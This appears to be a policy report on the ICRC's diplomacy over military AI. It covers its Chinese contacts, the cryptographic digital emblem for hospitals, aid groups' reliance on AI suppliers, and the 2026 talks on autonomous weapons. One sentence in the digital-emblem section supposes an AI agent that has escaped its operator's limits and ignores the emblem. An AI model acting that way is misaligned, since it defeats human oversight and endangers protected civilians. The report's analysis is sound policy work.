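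At the symposium that the ICRC and Tsinghua held in Beijing in December 2025, Chen Qi, the deputy director of CISS, said that prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons was unrealistic. He wanted engineers to build humanitarian law into the weapons and people to keep the final decision. His position conflicts with a large part of what the ICRC asks for. Other Chinese speakers were closer to the ICRC's view. Dai Huaicheng, of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, called for restraint by the major powers. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, wanted global red lines for high-risk and military AI and warned that AI models would not become safer by default.

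One participant in a closed session proposed that governments plan for "AI-driven crises" as they plan for disasters, with drills, shared incident reports and investigations afterwards. This is probably the most useful idea about extreme AI risk to come out of the ICRC's meetings in China, because it draws on skills relief organisations have. The participant is unnamed under the Chatham House Rule, and CISS notes that its account does not necessarily reflect the organisers' official opinions.

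These contacts have given the ICRC an audience that few Western campaigners could reach, but there is no public evidence that they have changed a Chinese weapons programme. One drawback is that the ICRC's published speeches in China praise the host's initiatives and do not discuss what the Chinese armed forces are building.

### American, Russian and European contacts

Elsewhere, there is less public evidence of contact on military technology, and most of it comes from conferences. In 2026 the ICRC lawyer Samit D'Cunha explained the plan to mark hospitals' computers in a talk at CyCon, a conference on cyber conflict run by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia. The audience for such a talk includes the military lawyers and cyber officers who would have to recognise the mark.

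The ICRC has also brought together experts from rival countries. At the 2022 launch of its report on a digital emblem, the panel in the ICRC's *Towards a Digital Emblem* included a national security analyst from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the Pentagon, and a researcher from Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company based in Moscow. Neither spoke for a government, so their participation is weak evidence of what the American or Russian armed forces would accept. In 2025 the head of the International Committee of Military Medicine, which links the medical services of many countries' armed forces, also supported the project.

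The ICRC has dealt with the US military for decades over prisoners, including those at Guantánamo Bay, so it can arrange meetings without a conference. Its meetings with Pentagon lawyers usually leave no published text, unlike its speeches at Chinese forums, so it would be wrong to conclude from the public record that it is closer to Beijing than to Washington. Its relations with Russia are more strained, as the refusal of access at Olenivka showed.

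### Campaigners and confidential diplomats

Campaign groups can blame governments in public, while the ICRC mostly avoids doing so in exchange for access. The two approaches can reinforce each other, as they did against blinding lasers. A government under public pressure may find it easier to adopt the ICRC's legal wording than to give in to its critics, and campaigners can quote the same wording to show that their demands are reasonable.

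This division of labour works worse for AI than it did for lasers or mines. Campaigners could photograph a minefield or pick up a manufacturer's leaflet, but the evidence about targeting software is in military computers. ICRC delegates are best placed to see it but have promised not to publish it, which leaves groups such as Human Rights Watch relying mostly on leaks. A delegate who passed them an army's records would help one investigation but might end the ICRC's visits to that country's prisons. Governments could close part of the gap by publishing error rates and investigation results.

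### Unofficial talks between rival powers

Private mediators arrange "track two" talks, in which experts who don't represent their governments test ideas and then report back informally. If an idea is poorly received, officials can truthfully say their government never proposed it.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue brought Chinese, American and other experts together for about two years to discuss AI in armed forces. In 2021 it published the resulting draft code of conduct for military systems that use AI. The code is not binding, but it showed that experts from rival countries could agree on a text. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's CISS have held a separate series of meetings on AI and national security since 2019.

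The talks that came closest to addressing extreme AI risk took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions to discuss AI safety. The neutral host was the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on the Middle East, rather than either of the Red Cross bodies. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings.

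It is hard to say what these talks achieved. When the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, experts from the two countries had been discussing military AI for five years. The talks may have helped bring about the agreement, or the two governments may have found it easy to make without them. Employees of AI companies can explain what a safety test involves, but they cannot promise that their government will let a rival see the results.

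### How a digital emblem would work

The ICRC's most detailed work with technology companies concerns a digital version of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. A pilot can see a red cross on a hospital roof, but someone attacking the hospital's network may see only numerical addresses. The ICRC has studied this problem with research institutions since 2020. After nearly four years of consultations, it chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

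ADEM relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the technical details. In practice, a hospital would use the system roughly as follows:

1. The hospital writes a short file that lists the internet addresses of its protected computers and the dates between which the emblem is valid, then signs it. The example in Linker's draft lasts about 31 days.
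2. An authority, such as a government, signs an endorsement confirming that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may use the emblem. It can limit the endorsement to certain addresses.
3. The hospital distributes the emblem through ordinary internet channels, such as the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.
4. A military cyber unit that comes across the hospital's network retrieves the emblem and checks the signatures. The result ranges from "unsigned" to "endorsed" by an authority the unit trusts.
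5. If the emblem is genuine, the unit leaves the computers alone. The law requires this, and nothing in the software enforces it.

Trust is the difficult part in wartime, because a unit may suspect that the enemy's government would endorse anything, including a military server. The design therefore allows several endorsements, so a hospital could also ask a neutral state or a humanitarian organisation to vouch for it. No central body would issue emblems or approve their use, as is already the case with painted emblems.

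Two ICRC advisers, D'Cunha and Vignati, explain why checking an emblem must also be undetectable. If a hospital could see that someone had checked its emblem, it would know an attacker was nearby, so attackers who wanted to stay hidden would stop checking. Similarly, a soldier who looks at a red cross through binoculars does not alert the hospital.

### Ways to abuse or ignore the emblem

An army could try to hide behind the emblem, as armies have sometimes hidden weapons in ambulances. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), a paper by security researchers, describes how a dishonest administrator could copy a simple emblem file onto unprotected machines. ADEM makes this harder because its signed file lists specific addresses. But the paper also describes how an army could get around such a list by sending its own traffic through a protected hospital computer. The researchers propose that the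 device generate a new emblem for each check.

Linker's draft requires that an address marked with the emblem serve only protected purposes. Many hospitals rent space in commercial data centres, where one machine may handle both a hospital's records and a retailer's orders. These hospitals might have to pay for separate systems before they could use the emblem. Nobody knows yet what the emblem will cost, and poorer hospitals may lack the money or the engineers to adopt it.

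The digital emblem could also show attackers where the hospitals are. In Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, Laurent Gisel answers that some people might have had the same fear about marked ambulances in 1864, and that the marking turned out to protect them. The comparison is fair for an army that wants to obey the law or at least avoid blame. But the emblem does not help against criminals who demand ransoms from anyone they can, or against a state that deliberately targets a hospital. It would do most to prevent accidental attacks, which are a serious danger when malicious code spreads by itself.

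The digital emblem may become more valuable as AI agents take over parts of cyber operations, because software can check a signature in a fraction of a second. An agent could therefore look for an emblem before entering each new computer. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* makes a similar point about automated operations in general. But somebody would have to instruct or train the agent to look, and the agent would have to obey. An agent that had already escaped its operator's limits might ignore the emblem too.

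### What the companies have promised

The emblem is still far from use. The ICRC developed a prototype with the university ETH Zurich and presented it on 9 July 2026 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Several National Societies have tested it, and the ICRC expects the next phase of testing to take several years. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers that writes many of the internet's standards, had only drafts in July, according to its *Digital Emblems (diem)*.

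States must also write the emblem into law. They could amend the technical annex of Additional Protocol I, as they might to add a new kind of signal light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a fourth protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which would take longer. Amending the annex would leave out the United States, which never joined the Protocol.

Companies have been supportive. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition that includes some of the world's largest technology companies, adopted a pledge a few weeks after the Red Cross conference of October 2024. According to D'Cunha and Vignati, the members promised to promote the emblem and to ensure that their products would be developed, distributed and used in compliance with humanitarian law. The second promise is much broader. To keep it, a company that sold AI to an army would have to find out what the army did with it, and some military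 customers would refuse to say.

Microsoft, one of the biggest sellers of AI, publicly backed the July launch and said it would explore how its products could display and recognise the emblem. This is real cooperation, but the company gives up little, because marking a hospital's servers won't lose Microsoft any customers or limit the models it trains or releases. The project also gives the ICRC working relationships with engineers, which it could use to raise harder questions.

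### Buying from the companies they may criticise

Humanitarian organisations also use AI. Staehelin told Xinhua that the ICRC uses it to match people looking for relatives, since an Arabic name may have several spellings, and that drones with AI help find landmines. The IFRC uses AI to analyse data and help recruit and train volunteers, according to Digital Watch's *International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies*.

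The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024 after finding that AI was already embedded in areas such as logistics and information management. Devidal, one of its senior policy advisers, says some staff were eager to use AI, others were afraid of it, and many did not really understand it. Under the policy, staff should begin with a humanitarian problem and then ask whether AI would help. They should use it only if it brings a clear benefit, and not if they lack effective safeguards or if it would replace contact with people in need. They should also be able to explain when, why and how they used it.

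These rules make sense but are difficult to apply to commercial products. Devidal acknowledges that most commercial AI systems are "black boxes" that an outside organisation can barely analyse. He also warns that paying for experts, training and computing power may wipe out any savings, and that the ICRC may then find it hard to leave its supplier.

Dependence on a supplier can threaten neutrality as well as budgets. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. An aid organisation that kept its records with the same company could have had trouble convincing people in Gaza that their data were safe. Political pressure on suppliers is a risk too. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International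 Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. (Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court.)

The three parts of the Movement tried to address these problems together in a resolution for their Council of Delegates, which met in Geneva on 3 and 4 December 2026. In an early draft from June, the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies in humanitarian action* (2026), they asked members to talk to technology developers, work with partners on AI that has guardrails, and develop guidance on "digital independence". They also proposed a working group. Most of the draft's verbs are soft, such as "encourages" and "proposes", and it covers humanitarian work, not limits on frontier AI.

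In the draft's background paper, the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement more bluntly advises members to avoid even a perceived association with companies that contribute directly to armed conflict. Applied strictly, this could rule out much of the cloud industry, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a large Pentagon contract since 2022. Chinese suppliers would raise the same question about the Chinese government. Open-source software offers more control, but the paper warns that it can be expensive to adopt and secure.

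It is not clear whether the council adopted the resolution. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Documents* page lists a later draft among the meeting's papers. News coverage, such as Europa Press' *Cruz Roja y Media Luna Roja piden más respeto*, reported the adoption of a resolution on humanitarian law but did not mention the one on technology.

### Does speaking out on AI endanger neutrality?

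A critic could argue that the ICRC has already taken sides by campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, since more than 100 states want new law on them and several major military powers do not. An officer from a country that opposes the treaty might start to see the ICRC's delegates as lobbyists and tell them less. Friendly remarks the ICRC makes in Beijing could also make US officials suspicious.

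The ICRC answers that it asks the same of every state and that preparing new humanitarian law is part of its mandate. Devidal adds that technology was never neutral. Whether to use AI and whom to buy it from are political choices that affect how governments and warring parties see the organisation. Staying silent would not keep the ICRC out of politics, because its staff would still need computers and would still work in wars where armies use AI.

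This argument is convincing for autonomous weapons. A ban would restrict some armies more than others, but so did the ban on landmines, and neutrality has never required a rule to affect everyone equally. No government is publicly known to have refused ICRC delegates access because of their views on AI, although the ICRC might well keep such a refusal confidential.

The answer is weaker for frontier AI, where the ICRC's legal mandate gives less support and a few companies would bear most of the cost of new rules. If the ICRC criticised a developer while buying from its competitor, the developer could reasonably ask whether the contract had influenced the criticism, and the public could ask the same about any silence over the ICRC's own supplier. Humanitarian organisations could make these suspicions easier to test by publishing which AI companies they pay and which give them free or discounted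 services.

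## What have the negotiations on military AI produced?

The ICRC has put more diplomatic effort into rules on autonomous weapons than into any other question about AI, so those talks are the fairest test of its influence. After twelve years of discussion, states agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years writing an "instrument". They did not agree that it would be a treaty, and they accepted neither of the bans the ICRC wants. States have produced only voluntary principles on other military uses of AI, and the United States and China declined to endorse those principles at the latest summit.

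### From expert meetings to a deadline

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW at expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), and in 2019 they adopted 11 non-binding principles. Governments disagreed even about basic vocabulary, and at one early session Russia and the United States objected to references to human control, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours a ban.

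The ICRC called for binding rules in May 2021. Two years later, 14 states, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, submitted a draft treaty to the expert group. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists the draft as "Protocol VI". In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly asked states to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026.

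CCW members chose something weaker the following month. They instructed the expert group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs [UNODA], 2025). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a carefully crafted formula" (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Governments that wanted a treaty could work under it alongside those that opposed one, because it left open whether there would be a treaty.

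In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric wanted states to finish a treaty by 2026. On 25 August 2026, with that deadline about to pass, they renewed their appeal. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines that target people autonomously. This time they wanted states to start work on a treaty, but they set no new date for finishing it. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the ICRC will have to win over his successor if it wants another joint appeal.

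### Four votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so it shows what states think better than the CCW does. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the committee asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
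| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the expert group's elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of an instrument by the CCW's members |

(The full Assembly votes again in December. It recorded 152 votes in favour in 2023, 166 in 2024 and 164 in 2025.)

The number of governments in support has hardly changed, but they have backed steadily stronger requests, which is probably the best evidence that the campaign for new rules has made progress. Governments can easily vote for a report, but voting for negotiations means accepting that there is something to negotiate. The ICRC took part in the campaign directly. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) records Spoljaric as one of the opening speakers at the May 2025 consultations.

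The opposition has become more powerful over the same period. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025 and 2026. Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against on 29 October 2026, and China abstained, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

The committee asked for "an instrument", which could be non-binding, so the 163 yes votes in October cannot be counted as 163 governments in favour of a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the November conference. By that count, at least 65 of the 163 states backed negotiations without saying publicly in Geneva that the result should be binding.

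### What the experts agreed and what they deleted

The expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Since 2024 it had worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of comments. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on that draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

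The final report contains the first description of lethal autonomous weapons that states have agreed on. The 2025 draft covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" without a human user's intervention in those tasks. The 2026 version covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets, and it excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. "Identify" had been one of the most disputed words. A government might argue that a weapon falls outside the rules because its soldiers identified the target when they loaded a description of it, even though the machine chose which vehicle to hit. The effect will depend on how states interpret the text, which Colombia wants them to read together with explanations the chair gave on the day they adopted it.

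States also accepted that armed forces must use these weapons under responsible human command and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The measures they listed for complying with the law were appropriate limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible.

Other passages disappeared in the last week, including the clause on traceability that the ICRC had defended in August. When delegates met again a few days after adopting the report, Brazil complained that references to traceability, reliability and predictability, present in every earlier version, were gone. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, also records Brazil's regret at the loss of clear wording against weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba and Panama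 regretted the absence of the ethical considerations. Austria said that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

Delegates disagreed about whether the report kept the two-tier structure of prohibitions and regulations. France and Spain said it did, and Cuba said it did not. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC concluded in a working paper that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition or restriction and had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law.

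### How the consensus rule works

Any one of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision by objecting. Even if each had only an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance of no objections would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. In practice, objections come mostly from the same few governments, so the outcome depends on what they will accept.

A government can use the rule to delay the work as well as to change its result. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the Review Conference, 16 November, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Russia also asked the conference to sharply limit the speaking rights of the European Union and other observers, and that the conference refused. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar dispute two years earlier, when the members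 could meet only informally. Their 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

The 2026 conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and it could not formally review how states were applying the existing protocols. Delegates settled the mandate on autonomous weapons at about 4.30 on Saturday morning, after the conference was due to end. Stop Killer Robots complained, according to Anews, that governments had kept observers out of many discussions. The ICRC also attends without a vote, so any general limit on observers could weaken its position too.

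### The text of the new mandate

News reports differed on what states had agreed. ABC Color wrote that they would open formal negotiations. A Reuters story on Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), described talks aiming to regulate the weapons. An Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), said states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord.

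Under the decision, the expert group is to "elaborate" by consensus an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that sets out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement that law. The word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision, according to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the final document. The conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak translates the replacement as "develop"). The group will also consider whether humanitarian law on these weapons needs codifying and developing. In 2028 it must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

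The main change since 2023 is that the group will write an instrument instead of "a set of elements" of one. The phrase about not prejudging the instrument's nature remains.

The absence of the word "negotiate" from the mandate matters less than the headlines suggested. In 2002 CCW members agreed to negotiate an instrument on explosives left behind by war without specifying that it would be binding, and they adopted a binding protocol a year later. In 2007 they agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, and in 2011 they gave up without a result. The mandate's wording won't change whether a government accepts a treaty or blocks it. But a government's objection to "negotiate" still shows that it did not want to be seen promising even to try to reach one.

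The amount of time may be a bigger problem. Negotiators considered or produced four versions of the mandate. The totals below assume that meetings start in 2027.

| Version | Product | Due | Meeting days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 30 |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 |
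| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 30 |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 20 |

The adopted decision combines the 2028 deadline from the proposal in the conference papers with the ten meeting days a year that the United States suggested. The group therefore has fewer days than any of the proposals would have given it, and a third less time than it needed to agree on the elements alone. Its first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027. Informal consultations will add to this time, as they did before, but small delegations find them harder to follow.

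Set against what the ICRC asked for, the decision looks like this:

| The ICRC's request | What states decided |
|---|---|
| Start negotiations at once | "Elaborate" an instrument from March 2027 |
| Make the result legally binding | Receive a recommendation on legal form in 2028 |
| Draft the rules within a year | Take two years |
| Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons | No such ban |
| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | No such ban |
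| Restrict all other autonomous weapons | Endorse the September elements, with flexible limits on targets, time, area and scale |

Only the outcome in the last row is close to what the ICRC wanted. The group may consider developing the law, so the ICRC can propose both bans again in March. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed" (Anews). This is true, but the group must adopt its report by consensus, so any member could close that path in 2028 by objecting to one sentence of the recommendation.

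### Why the United States, Russia, India and Israel resist

The United States set out its reasons in a working paper of 4 November 2026. The country argued that states could revise a non-binding instrument as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In September its delegate had praised the expert group's progress but asked for more time on unresolved questions, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, and suggested forming subgroups of specialists.

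The argument about revision is reasonable, since a definition written in 2026 may not fit the weapons of 2036 well. But states can also allow for revision in a treaty, for example by putting technical details in an annex that is easier to amend. The argument about speed is weaker. The United States wanted until the end of 2029 to produce a first version. By then, a protocol negotiated in a year could already be in force for the countries that wanted it.

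Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It expects such weapons to have major advantages, including reducing the harm that humanitarian law aims to prevent. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. A common rule on those terms could require very little, because a government could call almost any arrangement human control. Russia also insists that states discuss the subject only under the CCW, where it can block a decision.

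India is more concerned with timing and security. It called the September elements a strong and balanced foundation. It wanted the group to have enough time to keep deliberating, and wanted states to use the group to compare how they apply the agreed principles at home. It warned against stigmatising new technology or hampering legitimate research, and said that states live in different "security realities". India has fought wars with two nuclear-armed neighbours, so it has a reason to preserve its military options. It voted against the 2023 resolution but was not among the five opponents in 2026.

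Israel voted against the October 2026 resolution. ABC Color names Israel, Russia and the United States as the main source of obstruction at the conference because all three opposed a binding result. News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that the campaign group Lex International also counts Israel among the leading opponents of negotiations. In earlier CCW debates, Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that autonomy could make attacks more accurate.

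Three of these four governments argue that existing law is enough, a legal claim the ICRC can contest. India's security concern is harder to answer, because legal analysis cannot guarantee that a country's rivals will give up the same weapons. China, which abstained in October, said only that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

### Half full or half empty

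Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Thoni, the conference president, was pleased that states would start work on an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to "begin drafting" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

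The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity, although it considered the broad support for negotiations a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Before the conference, it had joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) in asking for one year of treaty negotiations. Max Tegmark, the physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, said that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

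These judgements differ mostly because people compared the outcome with different things. The mandate is an achievement given that the conference could not even adopt an agenda and could easily have ended with nothing, but it is a failure compared with the joint appeals. The claim that states are only now starting to draft is too generous, since the experts had been revising a common text since 2024. Tegmark's description is too harsh, because the group must now deliver an instrument and a recommendation by a fixed date.

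### Other military uses of AI

A separate UN process covers the uses of AI that the autonomous weapons talks leave out, such as software that recommends targets. In Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on AI in the military domain. The ICRC replied with recommendations on decision-support software and nuclear command. The following year, in Resolution 80/58, the Assembly arranged informal discussions, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026.

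The meeting's 13 sessions covered topics including nuclear weapons, cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, and unintended escalation, so it came closer to extreme AI risk than the talks on autonomous weapons have. It was open to every state, to humanitarian organisations and to companies, but *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta) reports that the United States, Israel and most of the large technology companies did not actively take part. Participants broadly agreed that they should meet again but not on what to do next, which they left to the General Assembly. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchange could grow into a single permanent forum, though they expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

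Joris and colleagues, who work for two human rights organisations, also criticise how participants framed the subject. Most of the legal discussion concerned humanitarian law, and most of the invited experts specialised in it. Participants paid little attention to whether armies may lawfully collect the personal data they use to train targeting software, or to the duties of the companies that supply the software. This is partly because the ICRC succeeded in getting diplomats to discuss military AI in terms of distinction, proportionality and precautions. These are rules for attacks, but much of what matters happens in companies' offices years before an attack. The ICRC has itself raised the role of technology companies, but few rules of humanitarian law bind them directly.

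Each REAIM summit on responsible military AI has produced a text, but support from the largest powers has declined. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, backed a call to action in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments endorsed a "blueprint" that included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. None of these texts is binding, so the refusals had little to do with legal obligations.

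### How much of this is the ICRC's doing?

The language on limits is the best evidence that the ICRC influenced the text. The four limits in the September 2026 elements, on targets, time, area and scale, are the ones it recommended in 2021. Several governments had adopted similar language in between, so the ICRC was not the only influence, but the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. The states weakened the ICRC's recommendation by requiring only appropriate limits and by not confining targets to objects that are military by nature.

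The ICRC has a weaker claim to the definition of autonomous weapons. The definition in the rolling text was very similar to the ICRC's own, but a 2012 US Defense Department directive had already defined such weapons in much the same way. The ICRC probably helped make this wording familiar in Geneva without having invented it.

The two-tier structure also has more than one source. The ICRC proposed it for autonomous weapons in 2021, and groups of European and other states adopted it soon afterwards. But the CCW's full title refers to "prohibitions or restrictions", so diplomats working under that treaty might well have arrived at the same structure without the ICRC's proposal.

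The ICRC's role in helping to set the agenda is easier to show. In September 2026, Austria, Panama and Cuba all cited the joint appeal when they asked for negotiations, so their diplomats evidently found it useful. But the appeals strengthened a demand that already existed. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban in 2012, when the ICRC was not yet asking for new rules, and the draft protocol from 14 states came five months before the first appeal.

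Opinion may have moved furthest on human control. Russia and the United States once resisted mentioning it, but in 2026 both accepted a report that requires control and human judgement. The ICRC, campaigners, scientists and many governments had argued for this for years, and Western armed forces had their own reasons to want commanders in charge. Nobody can say how much each contributed.

There is no evidence that the negotiations have changed what armies buy or how they fight. The most important change of position by a single government went against the ICRC, when the United States switched its vote from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. The switch followed a change of president, which suggests that elections in powerful countries affect the outcome more than well-drafted appeals do.

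### Should supporters negotiate elsewhere?

The supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate in the General Assembly or in separate talks, as the opponents of landmines did. They would escape the veto, would probably have enough votes, and could include the bans dropped from the experts' report. Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as a possible forum before the conference.

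Singapore made the best case against a premature binding treaty in September. It said many would consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Japan, in a 2024 submission to the UN, likewise preferred effective rules that included the leading military powers. Even South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned that moving the talks to another forum could deepen divisions.

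But a protocol under the CCW binds only the states that choose to join it. The ban on blinding lasers, which nobody opposed in the end, had 111 parties in May 2026, out of 128 CCW members. If the United States and Russia allowed a protocol on autonomous weapons to pass in 2028, they could still decline to ratify it. The consensus rule lets opponents shape the text without obliging them to join. Supporters of the CCW have to hope that governments are more likely to join a treaty they helped to write. That is plausible, but supporters may have to give up the ban on targeting people in exchange.

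Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol. A minority could then no longer block the start of negotiations. By custom, adopting the protocol would probably still require consensus, so a single state might still be able to veto it at that stage.

The Arms Trade Treaty offers a more promising model. States negotiated it at UN conferences that worked by consensus and included the major exporters. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013, its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The United States signed it but later renounced its signature, and China joined in 2020. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise go to the General Assembly in 2028 with whatever text the expert group has written by then. However, their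 opponents include the United States and Russia, whereas the three countries that blocked the arms trade text were isolated. The text would also already contain concessions that supporters had made to win those opponents over.

Starting negotiations in another forum in 2027 would produce a stronger treaty sooner, but it would give the major powers an excuse to abandon the expert group. If supporters wait until 2028, armies will use those two years to buy more of these weapons and will become more reluctant to give them up. Supporters would make better use of the time by announcing at the first session in March that they will take the text to a vote if the group fails to recommend a binding protocol. Russia has called discussion in any other forum counterproductive and India has warned against parallel rules, so both have some reason to take such an announcement seriously.
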